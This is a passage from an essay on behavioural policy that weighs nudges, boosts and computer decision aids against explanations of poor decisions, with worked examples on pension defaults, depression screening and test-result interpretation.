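A designer who wants to help people has to know what would be good for them. In one study cited by Callaway and colleagues, 68% of members of American retirement plans thought they were saving too little, which is some evidence that automatic enrolment helps people do what they already want. But saving more is not always wise, and the employer who sets the default rarely knows about an employee's credit card debt. Someone who puts $1,000 into a pension that grows by 5% a year, and as a result owes $1,000 more on a credit card at 20%, gains $50 in a year and pays $200 in interest. If the employer adds $500 to the pension, the same choice may be a good one.

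Beshears, Mason and Benartzi (2022), in *How to choose a default*, suggest starting from what people choose when there is no default. An employer can then estimate how each possible default would change the average contribution. This is better than guessing, but using these choices to decide what is good for people is circular. If present bias makes people save too little, the contributions they choose without a default will also be too low.

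What people do after a nudge doesn't settle the question either. Bernheim and Mueller-Gastell point out that a default can influence people because changing it takes effort or because it frames the choice. Someone who stays at a default rate of 3% may be content with it, may not think a better rate is worth the trouble, or may never have looked.

The case for automatic enrolment also depends on what a government values. Choukhmane estimates that it makes people better off overall if the policymaker is paternalistic or cares strongly about redistribution. It reduces inequality in retirement savings because it raises saving most among people who would otherwise have saved little. A government that only wanted people to get what they would choose for themselves would have much less reason to adopt it.

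Some nudges avoid most of this problem. *Taking Paternalism Out of Nudge* (Abdukadirov, King and Wille, 2016) distinguishes nudges where officials decide what is best from those where they don't. A patient who has agreed to take a medicine but keeps forgetting it will probably welcome a reminder. The Psychonomic Society's *You should read this article* describes a similar idea from the psychologist Szollosi and colleagues, who think a nudge can work when the designer and the person agree about the facts and the aim. A shop that puts fruit by the till will influence customers who want to eat healthily and agree that fruit is healthy.

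Being open about nudges would answer part of the objection, if nudges still work when people know about them. *Impact of Transparency on Nudge Effects* gives reasons to expect either result. People might resist a nudge to protect their freedom, or respond better because they understand it. *Emotion Beyond Bias* concludes that disclosure doesn't change how susceptible people are. If that is right, officials lose little by saying what they are doing and why. Callaway and colleagues see a similar advantage in their method. A designer has to write down the goal before the computer can work toward it, so other people can inspect the goal and object to it.

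### Nudging oneself

People can also set nudges for themselves. Reijula and Hertwig (2020) call this self-nudging and describe people who do it as "citizen choice architects". Someone who eats too many biscuits can keep them on a high shelf, and someone who never saves can schedule a transfer to savings for payday. Both use the same inertia as automatic enrolment, but people choose the aim themselves, so nobody else has to guess what they want.

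Reijula and Hertwig think self-nudging can strengthen people's control over their own lives and avoid worries about manipulation. People first have to understand why they keep failing, so self-nudging is partly education and close to a boost. It suits problems of self-control better than errors of judgment. Someone who knows they eat too many biscuits can move the tin, but a doctor who doesn't realise they are misreading test results has no reason to change anything.

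Designers can also help people nudge themselves towards their own aims. *Development and preliminary user testing of the DCIDA* describes a computer program for patients choosing a treatment. It uses nudges to direct their attention to the information and options that fit their values. The program's developers still accept that the designer of such a tool can't avoid some paternalism. The designer decides how to ask patients about their values and which treatments to list.

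## Whether the explanation settles the choice of intervention

Heindrich and colleagues, crediting Stanovich, write that the causes of poor decisions determine what, if anything, people should do about them. On that view, a hospital or an employer should find out why people err before choosing a remedy. But a remedy can work without an agreed explanation. Automatic enrolment gets people into pension schemes even though researchers disagree about why people stick with defaults. An explanation would still be useful if it ruled out some remedies or showed where they would stop working.

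### Matching the remedy to the error

Stanovich has a good reason for starting with the cause, because a missing rule calls for a lesson and a forgotten one only for a reminder. In 1991 the psychologist Hal Arkes proposed a scheme that matches remedies to many kinds of error. Soma and Tsuzuki (2014) summarise it in *Recent trends in research on decision making with respect to debiasing*. Arkes thought that some errors come from a poor strategy and others from automatic associations in memory. Still others come from the way people sense amounts, as when the gap between 5,000 and 10,000 yen feels larger than the gap between 100,000 and 105,000. Soma and Tsuzuki also show that a single mistake can have any of these causes. Suppose a manager keeps paying for a failing project:

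| Source of the error | Why the manager keeps paying | Remedy it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Poor strategy | They count money already spent as part of today's decision | Teach a better rule, or make it worth the effort of using one |
| Association | The reasons for starting come to mind more easily than the reasons for stopping | Ask why the first answer might be wrong |
| Sense of amounts | After losing £1 million, they hardly feel another £100,000 | Present the new loss by itself |

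Someone who sees only that the manager keeps paying can't tell which remedy to use. They could ask the manager for reasons to stop and see whether the decision changes, but then they have already tried one of the remedies.

The scheme also depends on the theory behind it. Arkes's example of a poor strategy is to choose the option that is best on the most important feature, and to use the next feature only to break a tie. Take-the-best works the same way, and it beat regression at judging new cases. Gigerenzer would ask where the person was using the rule before calling it an error.

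Even a remedy that suits the cause can fail if people get too much of it. Soma and Tsuzuki describe experiments on hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an event that one could have predicted it. Asking people to imagine other outcomes can reduce the bias. But people who had to list about ten showed more bias than people who had to list about three, probably because the difficulty of finding so many made the alternatives seem far-fetched.

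### What nudges and boosts assume

Grüne-Yanoff and Hertwig, who set out boosting as a programme for governments, make the fullest case that the explanation matters. *Nudge Versus Boost* (2016) lists eight conditions that separate the two kinds of policy. A boost works only if people can notice and stop an error, can learn the new skill, and want to use it. A nudge needs none of this, but its designer must know what people want and how much their wants differ, make fewer errors than they do, and mean well.

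Grüne-Yanoff and Hertwig argue that most errors are unlike optical illusions, which persist even when people know about them. If errors did persist in this way, a boost would have little chance of working. For example, when recognition is a poor guide, people often overrule the impression that a name they recognise must be the bigger or better one, and they take longer to answer when they do. This suggests that they check the impression before they accept it.

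So a theory of error can rule out a policy but can't do much more, because only two of the eight conditions are about the error. Most of the others concern people's goals and motivation, or the designer's judgment and good will. Grüne-Yanoff and Hertwig find that neither theory supports all the conditions its own policy needs. Supporters of nudging draw on research showing that experts make the same mistakes as everyone else, which is a reason to doubt the people who design nudges. Supporters of boosting have no theory of why people would bother to learn. Grüne-Yanoff and Hertwig think the gap between theory and policy is wider for nudging, though they acknowledge that Hertwig has contributed to the research behind boosts.

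People who disagree about why defaults work sometimes recommend the same default. One side thinks people stay with it out of inertia, and the other thinks they take it as advice. If employees stay out of inertia, a default should keep its influence even in a firm they distrust, but if they take it as advice, it should lose much of that influence. Here the explanation helps to predict where the policy will fail, but both sides would still choose the policy.

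### A faulty rule and a sufficient lesson

Even if people decide badly because they use poor heuristics, teaching them better ones may not be enough. A person who could learn a better rule doesn't need a better memory, but learning the rule is only part of what it takes to decide better.

Soma and Tsuzuki describe a model by Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke in which a person has to pass through four steps to correct a bias. They have to notice it, want to correct it, know its direction and size, and be able to adjust their answer. Suppose a lesson gives people an 80% chance of managing each step once they have managed the one before. Then the chance of managing all four is

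0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41

and most people still get the answer wrong. The 80% is only an illustration, and the model itself was untested when Soma and Tsuzuki described it. But it fits the tutored players who often failed to use the spider's web strategy on a road trip.

Better motivation may not be enough either. Larrick's (2004) review of remedies for bias, *Debiasing*, reports that rewards and accountability do little unless people already have the skills to do better. So training and rewards may each fail without the other.

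Even a lesson that works may not be worth giving. Someone who will make a choice only once may reasonably prefer good advice to a lesson. Grüne-Yanoff and Hertwig concede that patients may attach little value to understanding statistics and prefer to trust their doctor. They add that such trust is risky when doctors have conflicts of interest.

Heindrich and colleagues could reply that teaching lets people plan well in new situations where they have no software. This advantage over the other remedies is a reason to teach people even when a computer would do better today, but it doesn't show that teaching is enough.

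### A limit and a rule that fits inside it

Heindrich and colleagues are more careful about cognitive limits, and suggest that these might justify handing over some decisions. But a limit that rules out one way of deciding may still allow another.

Family doctors often look for depression with a 21-item questionnaire whose answers they have to weight and add up, which is a lot to do during a short appointment. Mirjam Jenny and colleagues replaced it with four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient has cried more than usual in the past week. The doctor stops at the first "no" and concludes that the patient doesn't have a clinically depressed mood, while four yeses indicate that the patient does. Grüne-Yanoff and Hertwig report that this rule detected depressed mood as well as two methods that used, on average, almost five times as much information. Here, the limits on doctors' time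 and memory were a reason to give them a shorter rule.

People can also get help with the part they find hard and still make the decision themselves. A doctor can write down how many of 1,000 women are ill and how many test positive, instead of having to remember the numbers. Other people can help too. Relatives choosing a treatment for someone who can't speak for themselves prefer to decide together. Renato Frey and colleagues found that families who did so predicted what the patient would want no less accurately than a single relative did.

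Handing the decision to a policymaker doesn't remove the limit either, because policymakers have limited minds as well.

### Trials of two remedies for the same decision

The category of bias alone doesn't tell an organisation whether to teach people or change how choices are presented. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias to Improve Organizational Decisions* (Fasolo, Heard and Scopelliti, 2024) reviewed 100 experiments published between 1986 and 2022. In 32 of them, researchers trained people, warned them or gave them feedback. In 62 they changed how the choice was presented, and in six they did both. Both approaches reduced errors in every category of bias. The review covers only published experiments, so it probably leaves out many failures.

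None of the 100 experiments directly compared teaching with changes in presentation. Comparing results across experiments isn't fair, because the teaching experiments averaged 232 participants and the presentation experiments 2,254, and more of the teaching experiments took place in laboratories. Fasolo and colleagues suggest choosing between the approaches by the features of the decision. They expect teaching to suit complex, uncertain decisions whose best answer is unknown, and changes in presentation to suit simple, stable decisions whose best answer is known. Future experiments would need to test this proposal.

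A few trials outside the review have compared a nudge with a boost. In one, described in Behavioral Scientist's *Building the Behavior Change Toolkit*, researchers tried to get hospital staff to wash their hands when they should. They randomly assigned one ward to a nudge, one to a boost that taught staff about the risks, and one to no intervention. Before the trial, staff in the three wards followed hand-washing rules between 44% and 57% of the time.

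| Ward | During the intervention | A week after it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Nudge | Almost 90% | 75% |
| Boost | 77% | About 77% |

The nudge worked better while it was in place, and the boost's effect lasted better. But a week after the trial ended, the two wards were almost level, and both were well above where they had started. Each condition had only one ward, so a new head nurse could have made as much difference as the intervention. A week is also too short to show whether the boost would have stayed ahead.

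*Boosting vs nudging sustainable energy consumption* reports a longer randomised trial that measured electricity and hot water use in a student dormitory for 29 weeks. The boosts saved more energy in total than the nudges and kept consumption more consistently low. This is better evidence that a boost's effect can last, but students in one dormitory may not behave like families who own their homes.

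A nudge's effect can last without people having learned anything. Brandon, Ferraro and colleagues (2026), in *Do The Effects of Nudges Persist?*, studied 38 field experiments with a widely used nudge that reduced households' energy use in the long term. To find out why, they compared homes after the original residents had moved out. If a home still uses less energy with new people in it, the earlier residents probably bought something like a better boiler. If the saving ends when they leave, it may have come from a habit. A nudge that leads someone to buy a boiler can therefore have a longer effect than teaching them something they later forget.

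Trials comparing computer support with teaching are even rarer, and Fasolo and colleagues left decision-support software out of their review. The planning games come closest to such a comparison. In the game about choosing projects, tutored players did much worse than the algorithm, though probably not because of limited memory. Even so, anyone who had to choose a project the next day would have done better to let the algorithm decide which experts to ask.

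### When each match works

The table below sets four explanations of bad decisions against the three interventions.

| Why people err | Teach a better rule | Let a computer decide | Nudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| They lack the capacity | Works if a simpler rule is good enough. Fails if every good rule asks too much of them. | Works if someone can state the goal and check the results. Fails if the person knows important facts that the computer doesn't. | Works if one option suits nearly everyone. Fails if the best option varies. |
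| They have a faulty rule or lack a good one | Works if they will use the new rule often. Fails if they choose once, years later. | Works even though they could learn. Fails if they must one day decide without it. | Works for the choice the designer controls. Fails when the same mistake turns up elsewhere. |
| Their rule doesn't fit the setting | Works if they also learn when the rule applies. Fails if they use the new rule everywhere. | Works if new cases resemble the ones it learned from. Fails if the setting changes. | Works if the designer can change the setting. Fails if people still meet the old one elsewhere. |
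| They know better but don't act on it | Works if practice turns the rule into a habit. Fails if the lesson repeats what they know. | Works if its answer takes effect by itself. Fails if they can ignore it. | Works if inertia carries them where they want to go. Fails if they have to keep making an effort. |

Whichever explanation is right, each of the three interventions could work under some conditions. When an intervention fails, the reason usually has to do with how often people face the choice, how much they differ, or who knows the goal.

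### A pension once in years

Some people put off saving because they don't understand compound growth. Soll, Milkman and Payne (2016) note the mistaken belief that investments grow by the same amount each year. Someone who believes this will expect £1,000 invested at 5% to become £3,000 after 40 years, but it becomes about £7,040. These people lack a rule they could easily learn, so by the inference that Heindrich and colleagues describe, an employer should teach it to them.

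Suppose 1,000 people join a firm, and a contribution of 6% of pay suits everyone except those with expensive credit card debts, who should pay these off first. Left to themselves, 400 people choose an unsuitable rate, and a two-hour lesson reduces this to 300. Alternatively, the firm can enrol everyone at 6%, and we can assume that nobody changes the rate. Or it can ask people about their debts and let a simple program set the default, which turns out wrong for one person in ten. These are the numbers who end up at an unsuitable rate:

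| Intervention | If 100 people have such debts | If 500 people have such debts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 400 |
| Lesson | 300 | 300 |
| Same default for everyone | 100 | 500 |
| Default based on a question about debt | 100 | 100 |

A single default is the best choice when people are much alike, even if a lack of knowledge caused the problem, but it does more harm than leaving them alone when they differ. Some people opt out of real defaults, which limits both the benefit and the harm. Grüne-Yanoff and Hertwig cite a comparison in which 49% of employees ended up at the default when it was 6%, and 28% when it was 3%.

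The lesson takes 2,000 hours of employees' time and prevents 100 mistakes, or 20 hours for each. If an hour is worth £15, that is £300 per mistake. The lesson would be worth this if a mistake typically cost someone £1,000 a year for many years, but not if it cost them £50 before they noticed and changed the rate. The firm could also print on the form what £1,000 will become by retirement, which corrects the misunderstanding at almost no cost.

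People also can't count on learning from experience when they rarely make a choice and its results come decades later. Learning is difficult too because, as Soma and Tsuzuki report from Tversky and Kahneman, chance makes the results of a decision hard to interpret, and people don't see what would have happened if they had chosen differently.

### A diagnosis every week

Suppose a doctor explains 250 positive test results a year and badly misjudges the patient's chance of being ill in 200 of them. The hospital's own laboratory sends 150 of the results, and the rest come from elsewhere. If the hospital prints the correct chance on its reports, the doctor misjudges only one in ten of those 150. If the doctor instead takes a two-hour lesson in turning percentages into counts, they misjudge half of all 250.

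| Intervention | Errors on hospital reports | Errors on other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Printed chance | 15 | 80 | 95 |
| Lesson | 75 | 50 | 125 |
| Both | 15 | 50 | 65 |

The doctor's lesson prevents 75 mistakes in the first year and takes less than two minutes for each one, compared with 20 hours for each pension mistake prevented. The two lessons are equally long and address similar gaps in knowledge. The doctor's takes so much less time per mistake because the doctor uses it several times a week. Printing the chance on results prevents more mistakes than the lesson does, but the lesson still helps with results that don't have the chance printed on them.

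The lesson also helps when the printed chance doesn't fit the patient. The figure of 7.8% for a positive mammogram assumes that 1% of the women have cancer. Suppose a woman has come because she found a lump, and 10% of such women have cancer. If the test works equally well for them, of 1,000 women like her, 80 of the 100 with cancer and about 86 of the 900 without it test positive. Her chance is 80 out of 166, or about 48%. A doctor who understands the counts can see why her chance is higher, instead of just reading out the 7.8% on the report. If the result might lead to major surgery, it would be worth having both a trained doctor and a program that takes the lump into account.

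Repetition alone won't teach the doctor any of this. Kahneman and the psychologist Gary Klein had long disagreed about how far to trust experts' intuition, but in their joint article, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they conclude that the quality of an intuitive judgment depends on how predictable the situation is and on whether the person has had a chance to learn its patterns. A doctor who never hears how the patients fared doesn't get that chance.

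### When people disagree about the goal

The doctor and the patient both want the right probability, but they may find it harder to agree on what to do about it, as may a patient and a health official. Grüne-Yanoff and Hertwig describe a study in which people read about a cancer test. When they read that it would reduce their chance of dying from the cancer by about a third, 80% said they would probably take it. Only 53% said so when the same benefit was described as a reduction from about 3 in 1,000 to about 2 in 1,000.

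An official who wants more people to take the test could use the misunderstanding by advertising the reduction of a third. Someone who wants people to decide for themselves would correct it by giving the numbers out of 1,000. The two could agree completely about why people overrate the benefit and still choose opposite policies because their goals differ.

Hertwig therefore advises policymakers to consider a boost when people's goals are uncertain, vary widely or conflict within the same person, and when the aim is lasting behaviour that carries over to other situations. His advice fits the pension example, where a single default did harm when half the employees had debts. A boost works less well when people want the same thing and will choose only once, since they gain little from a skill they won't use again.

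A policymaker may also have reasons of their own for choosing a nudge. In *Nudge versus Boost* (2020), Hertwig and Michael Ryall model a policymaker who can remove a bias permanently and at no cost, but whose goals sometimes differ from those of the people concerned. They show that the policymaker may leave the bias in place to use it for a nudge later, even when removing it would be better for everyone at the time.
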